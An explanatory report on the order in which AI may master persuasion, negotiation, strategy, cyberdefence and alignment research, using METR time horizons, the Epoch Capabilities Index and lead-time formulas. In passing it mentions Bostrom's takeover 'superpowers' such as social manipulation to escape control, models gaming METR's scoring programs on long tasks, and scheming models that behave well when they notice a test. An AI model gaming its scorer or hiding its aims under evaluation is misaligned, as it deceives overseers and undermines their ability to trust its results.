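# The order in which AI is likely to master persuasion, negotiation, strategy, cyberdefence and alignment research

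## What does it mean for one AI skill to arrive before another?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve at different skills at different rates. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text and then from feedback on its own answers, can write a working program in minutes but still get lost clicking through an ordinary website. Five skills matter especially for AI safety: persuasion, negotiation, strategy, cyberdefence and alignment research. Some of them could protect people against harms that others make possible, but that protection may be worth little if it comes late. The question is therefore which skill frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, will master first, and how long the others will take to follow.

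### The five skills

- Persuasion is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. A sample task is to talk for ten minutes with someone who has decided against a flu vaccination, so that the person books one.
- Negotiation is reaching an agreement with a party whose interests differ, and securing a good share of its value. A sample task is to buy a used delivery van when the price, the warranty and the handover date are all still open.
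- Strategy is choosing and revising a course of action over a long period, against or among others who also plan. A sample task is to run a simulated airline for five years while rival airlines change their routes and fares in response.
- Cyberdefence is finding and fixing weaknesses in computer systems, and detecting and stopping attacks on them. A sample task is to find the flaw that lets outsiders read patient records through a hospital's booking page, and to repair it without breaking the bookings.
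- Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A sample task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model behaves worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching.

These skills overlap. A buyer who talks down the price of a van is persuading as well as negotiating, though a good negotiator can also succeed by noticing that the seller cares more about the handover date than the money. Alignment research uses much the same practical research skills as capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able, whatever their aims.

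Other lists divide these skills differently. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, with separate entries for persuasion, political strategy, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence and AI development. It separates planning from the social modelling that a politician needs, whereas "strategy" as defined above includes both. Cyberdefence and alignment research have no entry, as one would expect in a list of dangers. The paper also notes that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply an ability that a model lacks. A model that plans well but persuades badly could have a person speak for it, so a missing skill does not always limit what a model can do with its other skills.

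### Where the question comes from, and why order might matter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided up machine ability in a similar way in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. Bostrom named six "superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives the use that an AI bent on taking control would have for each:

- intelligence amplification, for improving itself;
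- strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning human support and escaping control;
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure;
- technology research, for building military force or surveillance;
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest.

Bostrom counts an AI as having a superpower at a task only if it is substantially better at that task than the rest of civilisation combined.

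Bostrom was unsure whether an AI could have one of the six skills without the others. Building a machine with any one of them might require solving the whole problem of machine intelligence, and a system very good at improving AI could use that skill to acquire the rest. But he could also imagine a specialised engineering AI that was brilliant at designing technology and poor at everything else. If the skills do arrive together or in quick succession, their order matters only briefly.

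If AI skills arrive at different times, their order could matter a great deal. Suppose AI can defend computer systems a year before it can attack them. Software makers spend that year using it to find and fix holes in their code, and hospitals and power companies install the fixes. By the time criminals get an AI that can break in, many of the holes it would have found are gone. If criminals get their AI a year earlier instead, they can find holes faster than anyone can close them, and intruders are already inside systems when the defenders' AI arrives. In both cases AI has both skills by the end of the second year, but the damage is much greater when attack comes first. In reality the two skills are harder to separate, because both attackers and defenders start by finding holes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*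 that the same models can strengthen attackers as well as defenders.

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives another example of a potentially dangerous order, in which AI becomes strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning. Several plans for making AI safe also assume a particular order. Some rely on what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, where AI can greatly help safety but cannot yet disempower humanity.

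### Three thresholds of arrival

AI skills usually improve gradually, so saying which arrived first requires choosing the level of ability that counts as arrival. Three choices are common enough to distinguish.

The lowest standard is matching professionals in tests, and even this depends on which professionals are chosen. Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, call a system "Competent" at a task when it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and "Expert" when it reaches the 90th percentile. They compare it only with people who have the skill, so a system's written English is measured against that of literate, fluent speakers. A claim that AI now negotiates "like a professional" could mean either level.

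The next threshold is beating the best people in tests. Morris and colleagues reserve "Superhuman" for systems that outperform every human, and their examples include the chess program Stockfish. Chess suits this threshold because its ratings and world championship identify the best players. Persuasion has neither, so researchers must find the best human persuaders before they can show that an AI beats them.

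An AI skill reaches the last threshold when it changes outcomes in the world, for example by changing votes or contract terms, reducing the number of successful break-ins, or making AI models behave better. Morris and colleagues deliberately keep this out of their levels. They argue that if a system had to be in use before it counted, legal and social obstacles would delay the label for reasons unrelated to its ability. Leaving out those obstacles is sensible when grading AI systems, but a hospital manager who wants to know when AI will make the booking system safer has to take them into account.

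AI can also perform worse in use than in tests. Morris and colleagues judged the image generator DALL-E 2 to be "Expert" in principle but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. In computer security, models may do worse in practice because they face an opponent. AISI has tested whether models can carry out complete attacks on simulated company networks, but those networks were small and had no defenders, and the models started with a foothold. AISI therefore says its results do not show how the models would fare against defended systems.

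AI companies have set different thresholds for the same skill. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was that somebody had used the system to make AI development progress substantially faster than it had historically. The first compares a model with junior professionals, while the second requires an outcome in the world. A model could meet the first but not the second if, for example, a shortage of computer chips delayed its experiments.

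With thresholds this far apart, two skills can swap places. The dates below are invented:

| Threshold | Persuasion | Cyberdefence |
|---|---|---|
| Matches professionals in tests | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| Beats the best people in tests | Year 4 | Year 3 |
| Changes outcomes in the world | Year 6 | Year 4 |

AI might do well at persuasion in experiments before it does well at cyberdefence, but have a practical effect through cyberdefence first. The experiments use paid volunteers who read every message to the end, while outside the laboratory the same messages compete with hundreds of others and most people scroll past. A software company, by contrast, can send out a repair overnight. Two commentators who agree on these facts could therefore give different answers about which skill came first, depending on whether they mean experimental results or practical effect.

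### Lead time, time horizon and doubling time

Lead time is the time between one skill reaching a threshold and another reaching the same one. In the table, persuasion leads by one year at the lowest threshold, and cyberdefence leads by two years at the highest. Comparing persuasion in tests with cyberdefence in the world would give a meaningless figure of three years, because the thresholds are different.

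To estimate lead times before the skills arrive, researchers need a way to measure progress towards them. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The research non-profit METR publishes time horizons, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks and times them, or estimates the time where it has no reliable timings. It then has the AI attempt each task several times and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. For example, a model that nearly always succeeds at five-minute tasks, half the time at one-hour tasks and rarely at eight-hour tasks has a 50% time horizon of one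 hour. Its 80% time horizon is shorter, perhaps fifteen minutes, so a horizon is incomplete without its success rate.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success is about even across tasks of that length, but varies from task to task. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of about that length, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can take over an eight-hour working day, because METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who lacks an established employee's background knowledge, and its tasks are tidier than most work.

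Doubling time is how long it takes the time horizon of the best models to double. It turns a gap in ability into a lead time. If two skills share a doubling time and one has a horizon r times as long as the other, then

lead time = doubling time × log₂(r).

If AI's horizon in one skill is 64 times shorter than in another, the first skill is six doublings behind, or two years at four months per doubling. Gaps of that size are realistic, since METR (2026) says in a note on the measure's limits that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

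When doubling times differ, the order in which two skills arrive can depend on the threshold chosen, even within one kind of test. Suppose skill A has a horizon of 60 minutes that doubles every eight months, and skill B has a horizon of 15 minutes that doubles every four. A reaches two hours in month 8, and B in month 12. Both reach four hours in month 16. B then reaches sixteen hours in month 24, and A in month 32.

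Current measurements are too rough to show which of two skills came first if they arrived close together. In the same note, METR gives the usual error in its horizons as about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. A factor of two is one doubling, so with a doubling time of four months, the date at which a skill crossed a given level is uncertain by about four months either way. A three-month lead would be hard to tell from a tie. Estimates of doubling times also change, and AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026.

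The scale also fits some of the five skills much better than others. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are checkable, meaning that a computer can quickly score the results as right or wrong. Such tasks cover a good part of cyberdefence and some of alignment research, but hardly any of persuasion. In persuasion, a task's length is also a poor guide to its difficulty, because a one-minute appeal may be harder to get right than a day of leafleting.

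### Skill, willingness and permission

A system can have a skill without using it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* distinguishes capabilities, the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, from propensities, the behaviours it tends to show in real use. Shevlane and colleagues had already asked for separate tests of whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it would be inclined to.

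The distinction affects dates of arrival because an AI can fail a test through unwillingness as well as inability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI with high communication skill and little tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Someone who looked only at its score would conclude that the skill had not arrived. Retraining the model to be more willing to manipulate could then make persuasion seem to appear suddenly.

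They also show why willingness needs mathematics of its own. The standard model of a skill is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve and σ the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. With a tendency such as caution, too little and too much both do harm, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

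P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A is a constant that scales the peak to 1. For example, a system might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A reckless system picks the chance of $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10, though both may be able to calculate these averages. In experiments on six families of language models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted performance better from skill and tendency together than from either alone. The tendencies they measured were colour preference, risk aversion, extraversion and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge, so the persuasion case remains an illustration.

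Permission is separate from skill and willingness, and people grant it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* defines permission as what a system is authorised to do, and distinguishes it from "affordances", the technical means of doing it. However skilled or willing an AI is, it will not persuade anyone on a social media site if it can read posts there but is not permitted to publish any, or if it is permitted to publish but has no connection to the site.

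Permission mostly affects the third threshold. A company that bars its model from posting, signing contracts or changing live software can delay the effects of persuasion, negotiation or cyberdefence by years without changing the model's test scores. It cannot restrict an open-weight model this way, because the parameters are public and whoever runs a copy decides what that copy may do.

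## What do benchmarks and task-automation data show?

Most figures on AI progress come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that many models attempt. A single benchmark can show how fast one skill is improving, but comparing skills requires a common scale. The two scales in wide use are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, and both rely mainly on tasks with checkable results.

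### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's time horizons depend on human-timed tasks and a fitted curve, and the details of both affect how reliable they are. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the suite used up to mid-2026 held 228 software tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier. About four engineers typically attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate.

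Each AI then attempts every task six times. METR looks for successes in which the model gamed the scoring program, and people review the suspicious ones. The fitted curve links the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

In the formula, α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds of success are four to one, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(ln 4/β). On the tasks in METR's original paper, β averaged about 0.6, so the factor was about five.

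By early 2026 the gap was wider. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's summary of the best public models that spring, with time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 1.5 hours at 80%. That eightfold gap is three doublings, so at four months per doubling, a skill that requires 80% reliability would arrive a year after one that requires only 50%, even if the tasks were equally long. The reliability a skill requires could therefore affect the order as much as its difficulty does. An AI that finds software flaws can be useful despite frequent failures if a program checks each result, but a negotiator who ruins half their deals is not useful.

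### Software horizons since 2023

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth in 2024. The horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 (2023) to 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025).

Growth since then has been faster than people close to the data forecast. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

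In November METR published results from an enlarged suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The horizon has risen from four minutes to 40 hours in three and a half years, or about nine doublings. METR's original trend pointed to a horizon of 167 hours, a working month, in 2030. That is only two more doublings from 40 hours, which at the current pace would take until about the middle of 2027.

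### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, which Epoch AI finds tends to happen within one to three years. Saturation is a particular problem for time horizons, because METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if its suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, counted just 14 tasks that take humans between one and four hours, the range where most of 2025's progress occurred.

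For Opus 4.6 the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress. From May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time. Long tasks also gave models more opportunities to cheat. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The enlarged suite eases the shortage of long tasks, but the newest figures and those from the spring now come from different tests.

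The trend in METR's time horizons is much more secure than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, including the uncertainty in human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

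For lead times, an error that affects two skills equally cancels out, because only the ratio of their horizons matters.

### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's self-driving software. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving horizons grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

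For computer use, the lag is a factor of 40 to 100. That is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling, and METR itself put the lag at about two years. The cause may have been mundane. On one computer-use benchmark, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures its makers examined. One better tool could fix a weakness like that, and the lag would then close much faster than the trend implies.

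The 2025 horizons are far out of date, but large differences between domains persisted. In January 2026 METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when the best models' software horizons were several hours. METR also had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether those domains catch up with the others or stall. This matters a lot here because persuasion, negotiation and strategy are further from software than anything in the main cluster.

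### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI built a scale that needs no human times. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. The technique comes from educational testing, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. If some pupils sit both an easy paper and a hard one, an examiner can use their results to compare pupils who sat only one of the two. Epoch AI does the same with models that have taken several benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, models and benchmarks share one scale:

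expected score = σ(a(C − D))

This is again the standard model of a skill, where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. An AI model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability.

The index can put benchmarks in order. Suppose a test of bug repair has a difficulty of 150, a test of contract drafting is at 162, and the best models gain a point a month. Models should then reach 50% on bug repair a year before they do on contracts. The steepness of a benchmark's curve also matters. Epoch AI's charts show that when the curve is steep, a gain of a few index points can take models from failing most questions to answering most of them correctly. Two benchmarks could therefore swap places if the threshold were 90% instead of 50%.

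Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A gain from 150 to 160 may not add as much practical ability as a gain from 140 to 150. The index is better suited to ranking models and detecting whether AI progress as a whole is speeding up.

The index also treats ability as a single quantity, which is a bigger problem for questions of order. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the merged scale and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On mathematics benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170, but on software alone it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. If the same models can rank differently on two closely related skills, a rise in the merged score is weak evidence that models have become better negotiators.

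### A worked lead time

Suppose that one skill arrives when AI can do 8-hour tasks, and another when it can do 167-hour tasks. If both skills have the same horizon today and the same doubling time, the gap between them is

log₂(167/8) ≈ 4.4 doublings.

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, put the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days (4.2 months). At that pace, the second skill arrives 18 months after the first. The gap is 35 months if the doubling time is 8 months, and 9 months if it is 2.1 months. The 9-month gap would follow if AI progress doubled in speed everywhere. METR estimates that it has roughly doubled in speed at Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

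When the skills differ in more than the length of their tasks, the calculation needs each skill's own figures:

lead time = d₂ log₂(L₂/h₂) − d₁ log₂(L₁/h₁)

For each skill, L is the task length it requires, h is its present horizon, and d is the time that horizon takes to double. In the table, both skills start with a one-hour horizon that doubles every 4.2 months. The table then changes one thing at a time about the skill that requires 167-hour tasks.

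| Change to the 167-hour skill | Lead of the 8-hour skill |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| Doubles every 8 months | 46 months |
| Doubles every 2.1 months | 3 months |
| Starts at one minute | 43 months |
| Must succeed 80% of the time, not 50% (an eightfold gap) | 31 months |

Small changes in the inputs turn a gap of a year and a half into anything from about three months to almost four years. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that doubling times are equal across domains. METR's comparison gives little support for this, with doubling times of about 3 months for one mathematics contest and 20 months for self-driving.

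Even within software, doubling a task's length does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes the curve was close to straight, which is reassuring for the 8-hour skill but does not show what happens at 167 hours.

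The calculation also assumes that only length makes a task difficult. METR checks this with the slope β, and sets a benchmark's results aside if doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most models. Video questions fail the check because models do almost as well on long videos as on short ones. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

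Judgement may be another obstacle that task length does not measure. METR's November tests included tasks whose results a program cannot score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Grading an argument need not take long, so a model with a week-long software horizon can evidently fall short on a much shorter task.

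Finally, the calculation extends the trend beyond well-measured tasks. Of the 4.4 doublings between 8 and 167 hours, 3.4 lie above the 16-hour mark where METR stopped trusting its earlier suite. Month-long work also usually involves other people, while the tasks in METR's original suite were self-contained. In a note on the measure's limits, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. The question had no right answer because the suite had no tasks involving such feedback. METR adds that one prominent forecasting model puts the arrival of a fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050, depending on assumptions about how growth speeds up at long horizons.

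### AI in paid work

Tests on real work suggest that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, though they score about the same on the ECI. Two Claude models did, however, match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings. One small organisation's work is a narrow sample, but these habits would hold back an AI researcher or strategist, and an automatically scored test could easily miss them.

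The writer Ramez Naam estimated the size of the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. He converted models' ECI scores into the 80% time horizons they would imply on METR's scale. These were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 21 months at the pace since 2023. The conversion adds its own error, and the companies' data may include jobs that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain by measurement error alone. If it were the same for every skill, it would delay them all and leave their order unchanged. It is probably larger for skills that depend on knowing the people involved, such as negotiation, which would place those skills later in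 the order.

The best data on what organisations hand over to AI are about programming. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. New questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell to 986 in September 2026, about 99% below the 2022 level. That decline began years before ChatGPT, so AI explains only part of it.

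Spending has changed less. Malo and colleagues, who assembled these figures, found that purchased software's share of US investment had grown. They also cite Demirer and colleagues, who found that AI coding tools were associated with a larger increase in code changes than in finished releases. So in programming, where AI is strongest, progress on the third threshold of arrival (changing outcomes in the world) is well behind the test scores.

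### How far the data reach across the five skills

Cyberdefence has the best coverage, since AISI tracks its own time horizons for cyber tasks alongside those from METR. These measurements don't cover defence against a live opponent who reacts to each repair.

The data on alignment research cover engineering tasks, such as training a model or running an experiment. The field also needs judgement, which is harder to measure, and METR's November tests are the closest evidence on it. Alignment researchers routinely design evaluations, and every evaluation that AI designed in those tests failed. This is direct evidence against AI mastering alignment research early, but it is not conclusive because it covers only one type of task.

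Long software tasks test one part of strategy, the ability to keep to a goal through many steps and recover from mistakes. But they include no rivals who change their plans in response to what the AI does, as a competing airline would.

Benchmarks and task-automation data almost entirely omit persuasion and negotiation. Success in either depends on how another person responds, and none of the benchmarks in METR's comparison of domains put a model in conversation with someone it had to win over. The lead-time formula cannot place these skills without a horizon or a doubling time for them, so the evidence has to come from experiments in which models talk to people.

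## Why would some skills come earlier, and how have predictions fared?

Persuasion, negotiation and most of strategy have no time horizons to extrapolate, so forecasts about them depend on what makes a skill easy or hard for AI to learn. Seven factors seem to matter most. Forecasters have been predicting which skills AI will learn next for about a decade, and their record gives some idea of how far to trust this kind of reasoning.

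### Checking, practice and data

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a scorer marks each attempt, and training makes behaviour that earns high marks more likely. This works best when the scorer is quick, cheap to run and hard to fool. Cyberdefence often has such a scorer. To check a repair to a hospital's booking page, a program can rerun the attack that used to expose patient records, then make a test booking to confirm that the page still works. Persuasion is harder to score, because someone has to ask real people for their views before and after each conversation. In alignment research, a program can check whether an experiment ran, but not whether a method that works on today's models will still work on much more capable ones.

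Forecasting shows the same divide. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody learns the right answer. Much of strategy consists of conditional questions. For example, an airline has to judge whether its rivals would match a fare cut it may never make.

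Some skills also allow practice without people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the Go program AlphaGo has played perhaps a hundred million games against itself, compared with about 50,000 in a lifetime for the champion Lee Sedol. A model learning cyberdefence can attack and repair thousands of copies of the same program. Two copies of a model can negotiate the price of a van over and over, with the price as the score, but they share the same habits, and neither will walk out because it feels insulted by a low offer. The difference between simulated and real people matters most for persuasion. A simulated listener is persuaded when the model predicts that a person would be, so the persuader may learn to exploit mistakes in the prediction.

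Training data matter because language models start by learning from existing text. People have published enormous numbers of speeches, sermons and advertisements, and public code archives often include both a software flaw and its fix. Business negotiations mostly happen in private, and few sellers publish the lowest price they would have taken. Alignment research is a young field, and little has been written about it. Even plentiful data can lack the most useful information, since an archive of speeches rarely records who changed their mind.

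### Delay, opponents, money and cooperation

Long tasks slow learning down. If a model needs the result of one attempt before it can improve the next, it can learn from 144 ten-minute conversations in a day, but from only one year-long strategy in a year. Running many copies at once produces more results, but the first still takes a year. Long tasks also make it hard to tell which decision mattered. If an airline goes bankrupt in its fifth year, the cause could be an aircraft lease from the first year or the price of fuel. A computer can simulate five years in an hour, but the lessons are useful only to the extent that the simulated rivals behave like real ones.

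A skill is harder to keep when opponents adapt. A theorem stays proved, but attackers change their methods once a defender blocks them, and voters may learn to ignore messages that sound like a chatbot. Tests with a fixed set of flaws or listeners don't measure the effect of this adaptation. Alignment research usually has no opponent. An important exception is a scheming model, which covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend and so has reason to behave well whenever it notices a test.

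Developers also put more effort into skills that customers will pay for. Companies buy cyberdefence because break-ins are expensive, and sales and advertising create a market for persuasion. Alignment research earns money when it makes today's models reliable enough to sell, but work on the risks of future models brings in little. A developer who expects a large return can partly make up for the other causes by paying people to mark answers or build a better simulator.

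The last cause is the need for other people's cooperation, which affects real-world results much more than test results. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is fewer than four in every thousand voters targeted. A negotiator needs a counterpart with authority to sign, and a strategist needs an organisation to carry out the plan. Alignment researchers at an AI company can test a finding on the company's own models without having to persuade anyone outside it.

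### The order these causes predict

The ratings below are rough judgements from the reasoning above.

| Cause | Persuasion | Negotiation | Strategy | Cyberdefence | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results easy to check | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Mostly | Partly |
| Practice without people | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Training data | Plentiful | Scarce | Fair | Plentiful | Scarce |
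| Wait for feedback | Minutes | Hours to weeks | Months to years | Minutes to days | Days to months |
| Opponents adapt | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the model schemes |
| Revenue for developers | High | Fair | Fair | High | Indirect |
| Needs others' cooperation | Heavily | Heavily | Heavily | Somewhat | Little |

This suggests that, in tests, AI will master cyberdefence first, with persuasion close behind. Negotiation comes next, then alignment research, whose hardest tasks call for judgement that nobody can score easily. Strategy comes last because it does badly on most of the factors on the list. In real-world use, cyberdefence still leads, but alignment research moves up to second place and persuasion falls back because so few people stop to listen to attempts to persuade them.

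Predictions based on these causes differ most for persuasion. If ease of checking matters most, persuasion should come after negotiation, where the price provides a ready score. If data and quick feedback matter most, it should arrive about as early as cyberdefence. The evidence so far favours the earlier date. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. A skill can evidently arrive early without an easy way to score it automatically, at least when the task is short and the data are plentiful.

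In cyberdefence, AI should learn to repair known kinds of flaws well before it can stop a skilled intruder, because repairs can be checked and an intruder adapts to the defence. In alignment research, the engineering should likewise come before judging which experiments are worth running. AI can practise the engineering on small models at any hour, but that kind of judgement has few of the same advantages.

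### The case for one general ability

These causes would matter much less if a single general ability drove every skill. A model that reasons better and makes fewer mistakes should be better at negotiating and at fixing software, so the five skills might arrive close together. Similarly, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores.

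AI benchmarks show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The second figure should be much lower if skills such as mathematics and programming relied on separate abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one number per model predicts scores on 39 benchmarks well. The main pattern this number doesn't capture is "Claudiness", a profile of strengths and weaknesses typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

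Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Similarly, height correlates with reading ability among children aged five to fifteen only because both increase with age.

The number of abilities researchers find also depends on the tests they choose. A 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while an analysis by Ilić found a single factor. The *ADELE technical blog*, which compares the two, argues that such analyses need tests covering most of the relevant aspects of intelligence. The benchmarks behind these results largely leave out persuasion and negotiation with real people.

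Even if a single factor fully explained how models differ across these skills, the skills could still arrive far apart. In the earlier example of bug repair and contract drafting, the harder task would have come a year later even if every model ranked the same on both. The correlations are a good reason to doubt that one skill will stall for long while the others improve quickly, but a much weaker reason to expect the skills to arrive together. That would be likelier if progress were very fast, because doubling the best models' rate of improvement halves every gap.

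### Speed errors and order errors

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master cyberdefence in four years and negotiation in eight. If the skills arrive in two years and four, the forecaster was wrong only about speed, because both waits and the gap between them were half as long as expected. If negotiation arrives in two years and cyberdefence in four, the forecaster was also wrong about the order. One way to check for errors about order is therefore to shorten all the forecast waits by the same factor and see whether they match what happened.

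Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in an October 2023 post, which Tadepalli quotes, that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He gave no dates. Altman looks right so far on test results. AI has beaten expert persuaders, but it fell short of the standard expected of employees on every task in Epoch AI's trial of real work.

It is less clear whether Altman's prediction has come true outside the laboratory. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in the real world. Linch also distinguishes persuasion at the peak human level, such as Henry Kissinger's diplomacy, from superhuman persuasion. Altman did not say how much more persuasive than people an AI had to be, and beating debaters in text conversations is some way short of outdoing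 Kissinger. The "well before" part of his prediction also can't be judged until AI becomes superhuman at general intelligence.

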